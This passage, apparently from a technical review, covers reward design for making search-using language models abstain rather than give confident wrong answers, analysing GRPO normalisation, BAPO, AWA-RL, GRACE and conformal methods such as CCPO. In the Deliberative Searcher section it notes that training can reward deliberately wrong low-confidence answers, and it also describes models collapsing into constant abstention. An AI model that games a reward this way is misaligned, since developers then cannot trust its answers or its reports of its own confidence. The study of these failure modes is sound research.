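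They also tried a simpler remedy, adding the rewards first and skipping the division by the standard deviation, which would make the weights mean the same thing in every group. But the smaller model never learned the format, and none of its test outputs followed it. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without rescaling the format may have counted for too little.

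Normalising first does not prevent training from favouring the easier goal. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, whichever order they used. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. When they normalised first, this change raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

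*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test on search. Its system, MultiSearch, sends several queries at once and writes a merged summary of the results before it continues. The main reward measures the overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer. If the final answer is at least partly right, the system can also earn 0.1 for using enough queries and 0.1 if the reference answer appears in a summary. The figures below are average exact-match scores over seven question sets.

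| | Adding first | Normalising first |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.384 | 0.416 |
| 7B base | 0.403 | 0.445 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.400 | 0.422 |

All four models improved by 2 to 4 points. But the comparison changes more than the order. Normalising removes the scale of each reward, so a bonus of 0.1 can count as much as the reward for the answer unless it is given a smaller weight. Some of the gain may come from stronger rewards for searching widely and writing useful summaries. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the order affects confident errors.

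Outside language models, *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) used constrained group-relative training to manage a hybrid vehicle whose battery had to finish a trip near a target charge. The method included one penalty in the reward before normalising, then added further terms for meeting the target after normalising. It also set a minimum standard deviation so that tiny differences between nearly identical rollouts didn't become large advantages. The controller sustained the target 75.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for a constrained version of PPO. Because the method combined these changes, the result doesn't show how much the order of normalising and adding terms contributed on its own.

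### The Deliberative Searcher adds first

In the Deliberative Searcher, GRPO normalises the sum of the accuracy reward and the reliability reward weighted by λ, so λ cancels here too when all answers in a group are equally accurate. Suppose all five answers to a question are wrong, two of them marked certain and three uncertain. The certain answers get an advantage of −1.22 and the uncertain ones +0.82 at any positive λ, including the starting value of 0.01. Normalising each reward before applying λ would shrink these advantages to about −0.012 and +0.008. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a λ of 0.01 has almost no influence in either order.

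Early training therefore puts full pressure on the confidence labels for questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered only about a third of familiar questions correctly, even with the trained model's documents, so all-wrong groups were probably more common than all-right groups. Together, these groups would push the model towards marking answers uncertain, which is how the fixed-weight run collapsed. But this pressure was equally strong in the adaptive run, which recovered. A lower starting λ could have protected that run only through groups that mixed right and wrong answers.

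Changing the order in the Deliberative Searcher would also require new settings. With λ starting at 0.01 and growing by a few percent per update, normalising first would give the reliability term almost no influence for roughly the first hundred steps. The model would still have an incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with low confidence once λ passed the ratio of the spread of reliability scores to the spread of correctness in a group, which is 1 when the two vary equally. A fair test would require tuning λ separately for each order and then comparing accuracy, coverage and the false-certain rate.

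## Can rewards for saying "I don't know" do the same work without a constraint?

A developer can discourage confident errors without a constraint by rewarding "I don't know" less than a right answer but more than a wrong one. In theory this can reach nearly all the same trade-offs as a constraint, but the developer sets the penalty for an error and learns the error rate only after training. Three methods published in 2026, BAPO, AWA-RL and GRACE, reward a model for abstaining when search or the retrieved text is inadequate. In their main tests with 7-billion-parameter search models, BAPO and AWA-RL reduced wrong answers by 12 to 16 per hundred questions and correct answers by only one or two. The models still answered more than a quarter of questions wrongly, and none of the three papers includes a comparison with a constraint.

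### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues start from a confidence target and work out the penalty for a wrong answer. A developer can also start from the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, an answer with probability p of being right beats abstaining on average exactly when:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. At λ = 4, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

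| Chance of being right | Average score at λ = 1 | Average score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some methods give abstention a positive reward and wrong answers zero, which creates the same incentive as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Adding λ to each score and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0. A 4-point penalty for errors is therefore equivalent to a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, and GRPO computes identical advantages from both. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and adjusts the reward a for abstaining, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + a)/2.

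The value of λ doesn't determine how many errors the model makes. In an invented example, two models are trained at λ = 4. The first has a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions in every hundred and a 30% chance on the other 40, so it answers only the 60 and gets about 6 wrong. The second has an 85% chance on every question, so it answers all hundred and gets about 15 wrong. A developer who can accept 10 wrong answers per hundred has to measure the errors, change λ and train again, whereas constrained training adjusts λ as it runs.

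A fixed reward for abstaining does have a practical advantage, which Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Knowing When to Quit* for models that can stop partway through their reasoning. A limit on the abstention rate applies to all answers together, but the model has to decide about one answer at a time. With a fixed reward, it can stop as soon as the expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for stopping. They estimated the expected reward from continuing with a small classifier on the model's internal activations, but didn't test the method on search. When the model Phi-3 abstained on 90% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods and 16% without abstention.

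In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard school mathematics, with the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, ranging from 0 to 10. At λ = 0, the model got about 89% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. At λ = 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, which is about five fewer errors and one fewer correct answer per hundred problems. At λ = 10, it got only 2.75% wrong, but it abstained on 34% and got about 63% right. Raising λ from 1 to 10 therefore prevented about 3.5 errors per hundred problems but lost about 25 correct answers.

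Each penalty λ needed its own model. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with λ stated in its prompt, its behaviour changed only weakly as λ varied. Prompting alone had even less effect. They told 11 existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points, and the models typically still abstained on fewer than 1% of questions.

### How abstention takes over

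A reward for abstaining gives the model a shortcut, because "I don't know" requires no searching and earns the same reward every time, while a model that is still learning gets most of its answers wrong. Once the model abstains on every attempt, every advantage is zero and training can't correct this. *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) reported this problem in a system that looked up answers in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. When "no answer" earned the same reward as a correct answer, the system learned to give it every time. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles, and the one with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on everything. The one with λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but that rate fell to 10% by step 300.

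Even a tiny reward for abstaining can cause the collapse. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.05 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that maximized its expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right was above 5%, but the trained model abstained on 99.9% of test questions.

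GRPO's normalisation is a likely cause. If 15 of 16 rollouts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. Training discourages abstention only in groups that contain a correct rollout, and a model that hasn't yet learned to search produces fewer of these. After Zhang and colleagues had taught the model to search by having it imitate 5,000 worked examples from a larger model, an abstention reward of 0.2 led it to abstain on only 24% of questions.

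### BAPO: reward abstention when every attempt fails

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) first measured how ordinary training affects abstention. They gave 80 questions to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". The original model abstained on 19% of them, while ReSearch, a version trained to search with a correctness reward, abstained on fewer than 4%. Its accuracy was ten points higher, but its precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, rose only from 50.8% to 53.2%.

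BAPO (Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization) adds an abstention reward to GRPO. The model attempts each question eight times, and each attempt earns a score for how closely its answer overlaps with the reference. Every "I don't know" earns 0.5 if none of the eight attempts is right, and nothing otherwise. In the earlier birthplace example, two attempts found "Daegu", so the one that abstained would earn no abstention reward. If the other seven had all said "Seoul", it would earn 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe the overlap as character-level, which would give "Seoul" a score of 0.4 for sharing two letters with "Daegu", but the rule can work as intended only if wrong answers usually score zero.

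To avoid interfering with learning, this reward stays off early in training unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses, when it turns on so that the model doesn't stop abstaining. It turns on fully once the validation score has stalled for five steps. From then on, training also retries a question up to twice if the group produced neither a right answer nor an abstention. In the run with a 14-billion-parameter model, abstentions fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps and then rose above 25%.

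The other switch turns the reward off for any question on which the eight attempts contain four or more different answers, because Liu and colleagues take variety as a sign that the model is still exploring. But varied answers can also mean that the model is guessing and should abstain, so this switch may withhold the reward on some of the questions where abstaining is most appropriate.

BAPO's confidence threshold depends on how often the model abstains, and we can estimate it from the reward. If the other seven attempts all give answers, each with probability p of being right, an abstention earns 0.5 only when all seven are wrong, or 0.5(1 − p)⁷ on average. Answering earns more when p is above about 15%, which corresponds to λ of about 0.18. If the other seven all abstain, an abstention always earns 0.5 and the threshold rises to 50%. So the more a model abstains, the more BAPO encourages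 it to abstain, which helps explain why BAPO needs the switches.

Liu and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They tested on 200 questions from each of those sets, 200 from MuSiQue and 125 from Bamboogle, another set that requires combining facts. The table gives averages over the four test sets. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

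| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, % of questions | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a prompt that allows abstention | 39.1 | 42.3 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuned on correct attempts and suitable abstentions | 21.7 | 18.8 | 59.5 |
| GRPO with a correctness reward | 51.7 | 48.3 | 0 |
| BAPO | 50.5 | 35.9 | 13.6 |

For every hundred questions, BAPO avoided about twelve wrong answers and lost about one correct answer. The paper reports this as an 11.8% relative gain in precision, which is 6.1 percentage points. The 3- and 14-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern, losing 0.3 and 2.6 points of accuracy and gaining 7.8 and 9.1 points of precision. With only 200 questions in a set, a change of one point is two questions.

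The abstentions were mostly sensible. Liu and colleagues gave the GRPO-trained model five attempts at each question that the BAPO-trained model had declined, and it failed on about three quarters of those questions. One question asked for the birthplace of the director of *Winds of the Pampas*. Neither 14-billion-parameter model found a page about the film. The BAPO-trained model abstained, while the GRPO-trained model identified the director as Ralph Pappier, whose name was in the search results, and answered "Shanghai, China".

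The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, used the 3-billion-parameter model.

| % of questions | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO | 44.8 | 38.4 | 16.8 |
| Without the switch for varied answers | 43.3 | 36.3 | 20.4 |
| Without either switch | 37.8 | 27.0 | 35.2 |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6 | 16.3 | 53.1 |

Liu and colleagues describe the last row as extreme over-conservatism. That version gives 14 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, but also 22 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 0.64 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

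Without the 5% floor on abstentions, the model stopped abstaining during the early stage and never started again. That run should have resembled ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 45.1% for GRPO. This gap suggests that single runs can differ by several points by chance, so the smaller differences in the ablations are hard to interpret.

### AWA-RL: set the reward question by question

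AWA-RL, or Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning, starts from a search model that never abstains and measures how often it answers each training question correctly. If that success rate is p, the starting reward for abstaining on the question is:

1 − p^γ

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is higher than the abstention reward. Zhang and colleagues call γ, which lies between 0 and 1, the "courage" factor, and a smaller γ makes abstaining less attractive. They also treat any success rate below 5% as 5%, so that the model keeps trying hard questions.

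| Earlier success rate | Reward at γ = 1 | Reward at γ = 0.5 | Reward at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On a question that the earlier model answered correctly 30% of the time, the new model needs a 70% chance of being right to justify answering when γ is 1, but only a 21% chance when γ is 0.2. An attempt that has found the right passage can meet either threshold.

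*TIAR* (2026) gives a related argument for varying the reward. It argues that TruthRL, a 2025 method that scores answers 1, 0 and −1, treats all questions as equally difficult because it fixes the threshold at 50%. But a fixed threshold already allows for difficulty, because the model is less likely to be right on hard questions. A wrong answer to a hard question doesn't obviously do more harm than a wrong answer to an easy one. Varying the reward is easier to defend as a way to keep training stable than as a measure of the harm an error does.

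During training, AWA-RL also corrects the reward for abstaining. It derives an expected abstention rate from the average of p^γ over a batch, then lowers the reward if the model abstains more than expected and raises it if the model abstains less. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and a question's starting reward is 0.13. If the actual rate is 60%, the reward falls to about −0.44, which makes abstaining worse than a wrong answer. If the actual rate is 10%, the reward rises to about 0.56. Zhang and colleagues smooth the measured rate over several steps so that one unusual batch doesn't cause a large change.

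This comes close to a constraint because training measures its distance from a target rate and adjusts a reward in response. But the target is an abstention rate rather than an error rate, and it follows from γ and the model's earlier success rather than from a limit the developer chose. The adjustment also depends on recent rates, whereas a multiplier keeps growing as long as the constraint is violated.

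The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after it had been trained on the 5,000 worked examples, with 16 rollouts for each of 5,000 training questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A judge model also scored whether the cited documents supported each answer. Training normalised these scores and the answer reward separately before adding them. The figures below are averages over tests on 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

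| % of questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 0.556 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 0.553 |
| Fixed reward of 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 0.561 |
| Fixed reward of 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | 0.550 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 0.585 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4 | 21.0 | 30.6 | 0.568 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 0.561 |

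With γ at 0.2, precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, the reported gain of 10.3 points, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The change in accuracy varied by dataset, with a fall of 8.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and slight rises on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Without the worked examples, the same setting raised precision from 50.0% to 59.1% and lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 45.9%.

AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed reward depends on how many errors the developer will accept. At about 28 wrong answers per hundred questions, AWA-RL gave four more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2. At error rates between 16% and 21%, interpolating between the fixed rewards suggests an advantage of only about one correct answer per hundred.

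Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data without rewarding abstention. When these made up 30% of the data, the model that had seen worked examples abstained on only 2% of test questions, compared with 52% for the model that had not seen worked examples.

### The price hidden in a combined score

RA-F1, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy:

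RA-F1 = 2 · precision · accuracy / (precision + accuracy)

The paper gives the improvement as both 2.9% and 5.2%. The score rose from 0.556 to 0.585, which is a gain of 2.9 percentage points, or 5.2% relative to the starting score.

With accuracy and abstentions written as shares of all questions, RA-F1 simplifies to 2 · accuracy / (2 − abstentions). Answering one more question therefore raises the score if the chance of being right is above half the current RA-F1. At an RA-F1 of 0.585, that threshold is about 29%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.41. So a developer who chooses γ by RA-F1 treats a wrong answer as less than half as bad as a correct answer is good.

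Liu and colleagues rank models by a score they call reliability, which differs from the Deliberative Searcher's measure. It is a weighted average of precision and accuracy that simplifies to accuracy · (1 + abstention rate). For the 7-billion-parameter BAPO model, answering raises this score when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold, which is about 44% on average but only 24% on MuSiQue. Under both scores, the threshold is lower where the model does worse, so neither applies a constant penalty to errors.

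The ranking can change with λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. At λ = 1, AWA-RL scores 25.0 per hundred questions with γ at 0.2 and 29.9 with γ at 1, while a fixed reward of 0.6 scores 29.7. At λ = 4, a system needs at least 80% precision to avoid a negative score. No row in the AWA-RL table averages that, so every row scores below zero and a system that always abstained would do better.

### GRACE: teach the model when the evidence is missing

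BAPO and AWA-RL use the model's own failures to judge whether a question is too hard. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on examples known to contain or lack the necessary evidence. The model receives a question and a few retrieved passages and can't search again. It has to quote the supporting evidence and answer, or state that the passages are insufficient. If it states that they are insufficient, it may still answer from memory, but that answer carries a warning and earns no reward.

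To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues ran each question through five retrieval methods: keyword search, search by similarity of meaning, the same search followed by reranking, random selection, and an oracle that supplies the correct passages. They split the results from each method in half, then added any missing supporting passages to one half and replaced the supporting passages in the other with distracting ones. The model can't tell the halves apart by checking whether the passages are on topic, because most passages in both halves come from a search for the same question.

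The reward has stages, and a failure at one stage blocks the later ones:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly reports insufficient evidence | 1.5 |
| Correctly reports sufficient evidence | 1.5, plus a score for the quoted evidence and the answer |

If half the questions have sufficient evidence and half don't, a model that always reported insufficient evidence would earn 1.0 on average. A model that always claimed sufficient evidence would earn 1.0 plus half the content score, so constant abstention never earns more. The content score also favours answering when the model is unsure. If a good quotation and answer add 1 point, the model should claim sufficient evidence whenever the chance that it has it is more than one-third.

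Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,600 questions from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and 2,000 from HotpotQA. They tested the models on 1,451 QASPER questions and 500 HotpotQA questions. They counted a test question as unanswerable if the retriever missed the supporting passages. ARENA and TrustAlign are earlier methods for training models to use retrieved evidence.

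| Judged correct, % | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, TrustAlign | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 70.6 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 89.2 |
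| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.9 | 44.6 |

GRACE gave Qwen3-4B the best balance, although the model's overall accuracy on QASPER rose only from 72.5% to 74.4% because most QASPER questions are answerable. On HotpotQA, GRACE corrected Llama's tendency to abstain too much, but the trained model detected missing evidence less than half the time. Supervised training on the same data gave Llama slightly higher overall accuracy on HotpotQA than GRACE did, 72.4% compared with 70.8%.

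Qwen3-4B trained with GRACE also beat Search-R1 on HotpotQA, by 81.2% to 66.0%. But Zhao and colleagues allowed Search-R1 only one turn and counted a request for another search as an abstention, so the comparison doesn't show how Search-R1 performs when it can keep searching.

Ablations on HotpotQA support the use of varied retrieval. Training on passages from one retriever lowered overall accuracy from 81.2% to 78.4%. Skipping the insertion and removal of passages raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.0% with that same retriever but lowered it from 83.6% to 80.6% with an unfamiliar one. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, and these differences amount to 4 to 15 questions. GRACE also needs training data that marks the supporting passages, which a live web search doesn't supply.

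### A separate check on the answer

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared both approaches on Qwen3-14B without search in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They used an equivalent score with a stated threshold τ, in which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining earns 0.

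Their changes to the reinforcement learning, such as varying the threshold during training, gave no consistent gains. The separate selector did better. On TriviaQA, it answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, while filtering answers by the original model's calibrated confidence answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On NQ-Open, which it wasn't trained on, the selector beat the filter but still scored below a system that always abstained.

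Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for each reinforcement learning run and 2,000 for the selector, so a larger run might have given a different result. Still, their findings suggest a baseline that the search papers lack. Liu and colleagues tested confidence filters on search, but apparently on the untrained model, which was about ten points less accurate than the GRPO-trained one. They didn't report how well a filter works on the GRPO-trained model, so BAPO's advantage over this approach, which takes less compute, is unknown.

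### Avoiding the collapse, and the missing comparison

BAPO prevents constant abstention mainly by withholding the abstention reward until accuracy stops improving. This requires detecting that point correctly and keeping the model abstaining occasionally until then. AWA-RL lowers the reward as soon as the model abstains too often, so it can correct a bad start, but it first needs a trained model and a pass through the training questions to estimate their difficulty. GRACE balances its data so that constant abstention is never advantageous, which requires knowing in advance where the evidence is.

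Training with a constraint would still require protection against abstaining too often, because a model that abstains on every question meets any limit on wrong answers. The Deliberative Searcher's fixed-weight run collapsed in a similar way.

The baselines in these papers are prompts, supervised training, correctness rewards, fixed abstention rewards and other trained systems. None of them adjusts a multiplier to meet a stated limit on errors, and Yin and colleagues didn't compare the Deliberative Searcher with an abstention reward. At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL answers 27.9% of questions wrongly and 52.9% correctly. A direct test could train the same model on the same data with a limit of 27.9% on wrong answers, which would show whether the constraint gives more or fewer correct answers at the same error rate. Repeating the test with a limit of 10% would show whether constrained training can reach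 an error rate that no AWA-RL setting reached without abstaining on almost every question.

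## Can training guarantee a chosen level of reliability?

Training alone can't guarantee how reliable a system will be on new questions. In the mathematics tests by Girgis and colleagues, models met their correctness thresholds on the training questions but missed them on the test questions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can give a guarantee by measuring the finished system on questions held back from training and adjusting a threshold. The guarantee is that a set of answers will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, which is weaker than guaranteeing that a single answer will be right 90% of the time. Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO) adds this method to constrained training. In its experiments, training lowered the cost of meeting the guarantee, but the guarantee itself came from conformal prediction.

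### From a score to a set of answers

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.55 to Seoul as Bong Joon-ho's birthplace, 0.25 to Daegu and 0.12 to Busan. Its most likely answer is wrong. Conformal prediction instead returns every answer that passes a threshold, which it sets from data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure:

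1. Collect n questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as one minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, sort the scores, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

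With 200 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the model returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.20, in this case Seoul and Daegu.

The procedure works because the score of a new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The score is therefore at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 181/201, or just over 90%, and when it is, the set contains the right answer. The share of questions for which this happens is called the conformal coverage. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A model with random probabilities would also reach 90%, but only by returning most of the possible answers.

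### A controller for two language models

Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, combine a cheap base model with a stronger, more expensive guide model. In each round, the base model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The guide model reads both and replies that the answer is right, or gives a correction, without any reasoning of its own. This keeps the guide cheap, because API providers charge much less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. A controller then chooses one of three actions:

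- accept the base model's answer
- accept the guide model's answer
- continue to another round, in which the base model sees the earlier attempts and the guide's replies

The system stops after at most four rounds. The controller is a small neural network with three layers of 64 units. Its inputs include the guide's verdict and uncertainty, the round number and the guide tokens used so far. Si and colleagues train only this network, so CCPO can't improve how well either language model searches or how accurately it states its confidence.

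The system produces a set of answers by following every action to which the controller gives a probability of at least κ. Suppose the controller gives 0.5 to the base answer, 0.3 to the guide answer and 0.2 to continuing. If κ is 0.25, the system returns both answers and stops. If κ is 0.15, it keeps both and also runs another round, which may add more. Lowering κ therefore adds answers and requires more computation, up to eight answers over four rounds.

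The training problem is:

minimise E[cost] subject to P(Y\* ∈ C(Q) or Y\* ∉ 𝒴(Q)) ≥ 1 − α

Here Q is the question, Y\* is the right answer and C(Q) is the set that the system returns. 𝒴(Q) contains every answer that the two models would give if the system ran all four rounds. The second half of the constraint exempts questions that no sequence of actions could answer. An optional term in the cost penalises large sets. *C3PO* reverses the roles of cost and reliability. It limits the probability that cost exceeds a budget and aims to keep its answers close to those of the most powerful model.

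### Moving the threshold

The controller learns through a version of Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization. This version can't enforce the coverage requirement by itself because it replaces conformal coverage with an upper bound that is easier to estimate. The bound can exceed 90% even when true coverage falls short.

CCPO therefore also adjusts κ during training, using a rule from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*. In terms of κ, the rule is:

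κ ← κ − η · (m − α)

where m is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it covered it. With α = 0.1, a step size η of 0.01 and κ at 0.200, one question has the following effect:

| | m | Change in κ | New κ | Later sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 0 | +0.001 | 0.201 | Slightly smaller |
| Missed | 1 | −0.009 | 0.191 | Larger |

One miss changes κ by as much as nine covered questions change it in the opposite direction, so κ stays steady on average when the system misses 10% of the time. The rule resembles the multiplier update, but it changes how many answers the system returns, while a multiplier changes what the model learns.

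Si and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, so κ rises after a miss. The system would then return fewer answers and miss more often. The threshold in the original rule also rises after a miss, but a higher threshold there allows more answers. The experiments came close to their targets, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the code.

With a fixed step size, this rule has the same weakness as the multiplier. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal coverage meets its target on average over the long run, but at individual moments keeps returning to both 0% and 100%, even when the model and the source of questions never change. Shrinking the steps over time removes these swings if the model's scores settle. A controller that trains for 1,500 to 2,000 steps on at most 1,000 questions may not have settled.

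Si and colleagues therefore freeze the trained controller and set κ again by the standard procedure, using 200 held-out questions. This amounts to finding the highest κ at which the system covers at least 181 of them. The guarantee comes from this last step, so it would hold even for a badly trained controller.

### What the experiments found

The base models were LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the guide was GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, the system could search Wikipedia. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, it had no search tool because Google's API, at $5 per thousand calls, exceeded the budget. Only the HotpotQA results involve search, and the controller did not choose when to search.

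UALA, one of the baselines, accepts an answer when GPT-4o's uncertainty is below a fixed threshold. The others train the controller with Constrained Policy Optimization, either alone or followed by one of the two ways of setting κ. Each cell gives the API cost in cents for the test set of 200 questions, the conformal coverage in percent (the target was 90%) and the average number of answers.

| | HotpotQA, LLaMA-2 | HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2 | MMLU, LLaMA-2 | MMLU, LLaMA-3.2 |
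|---|---|---|---|---|
| UALA | 9.2 / 92.3 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 92.3 / 2.0 | 17.0 / 92.0 / 2.0 | 16.1 / 89.3 / 2.0 |
| Constrained training alone | 4.7 / 83.2 / 1.0 | 4.7 / 82.9 / 1.0 | 9.2 / 70.0 / 1.0 | 6.8 / 86.0 / 1.0 |
| With final calibration | 7.8 / 90.5 / 2.2 | 8.0 / 93.2 / 3.6 | 22.3 / 90.2 / 4.2 | 12.1 / 91.7 / 2.4 |
| With running threshold | 7.5 / 89.7 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 87.5 / 3.1 | 19.1 / 90.1 / 3.5 | 11.8 / 87.8 / 2.5 |
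| CCPO | 6.6 / 90.2 / 2.4 | 7.1 / 90.1 / 3.2 | 7.9 / 92.0 / 2.1 | 10.8 / 90.1 / 2.7 |

CCPO was the cheapest method that reached 90% in every column. Si and colleagues report savings of up to 30%, but those in the table range from 8% to 58%. Compared with the cheaper of the two baselines that also set κ, CCPO saved 12% in both HotpotQA tests, and 58% and 8% on MMLU. Compared with UALA, it saved between 12% and 53%. These costs exclude the computing needed to run the open base models.

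Most of the cost saving relative to a large model comes from the division of labour. Running GPT-4o alone on HotpotQA, with the model also controlling when to stop, cost 827 cents for a similar conformal coverage of 90.8%. UALA, which has no trained controller, cost about 9 cents, and CCPO saved at most another two or three cents.

Constrained training alone returned one answer per question and fell short of 90% in every test. CCPO reached 90% by returning more answers. Two answers is a lot on MMLU, where each question has only four options, but one baseline averaged 4.2, which suggests that the count includes repeats. With a penalty on set size, CCPO needed only 1.5 answers on average in the LLaMA-2 test on MMLU, at almost the same cost. GPT-4o as the controller reached 93% in that test with a single answer, but cost about three times as much.

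The advantage disappeared at a target of 80%, which Si and colleagues tested in three of the four settings. CCPO cost practically the same as UALA in all three. On MMLU with LLaMA-2, it covered 80.1% of questions, compared with UALA's 88.9%, and averaged only 0.9 answers per question, so at least one question in ten got no answer. At a target of 95%, tested on HotpotQA with LLaMA-3.2, CCPO covered 95.4% of questions and cost 39% less than UALA, but it returned an average of 3.4 answers per question.

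### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

CCPO counts a question as covered if neither model could ever answer it, so 90% conformal coverage can mean that fewer than 90% of users receive the right answer. If 30 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, the system would meet its target by covering 60 of the other 70. Si and colleagues don't report the share of unanswerable questions, and their results put only a loose ceiling on it. On HotpotQA with LLaMA-2, a controller that chose at random scored 57.8%, which includes every unanswerable question. CCPO's sets therefore contained the right answer for between 32% and 90% of questions.

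The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to questions that get a single answer, which users would naturally read as confident. Suppose the system returns one answer to each of 50 questions and is right on 42, and returns several answers to each of another 50 and includes the right one for 48. Its conformal coverage is 90%, but 16% of its single answers are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring conformal coverage separately for each set size, but Si and colleagues don't report this. Without those figures, CCPO's results can't be compared with the Deliberative Searcher's false-certain rate.

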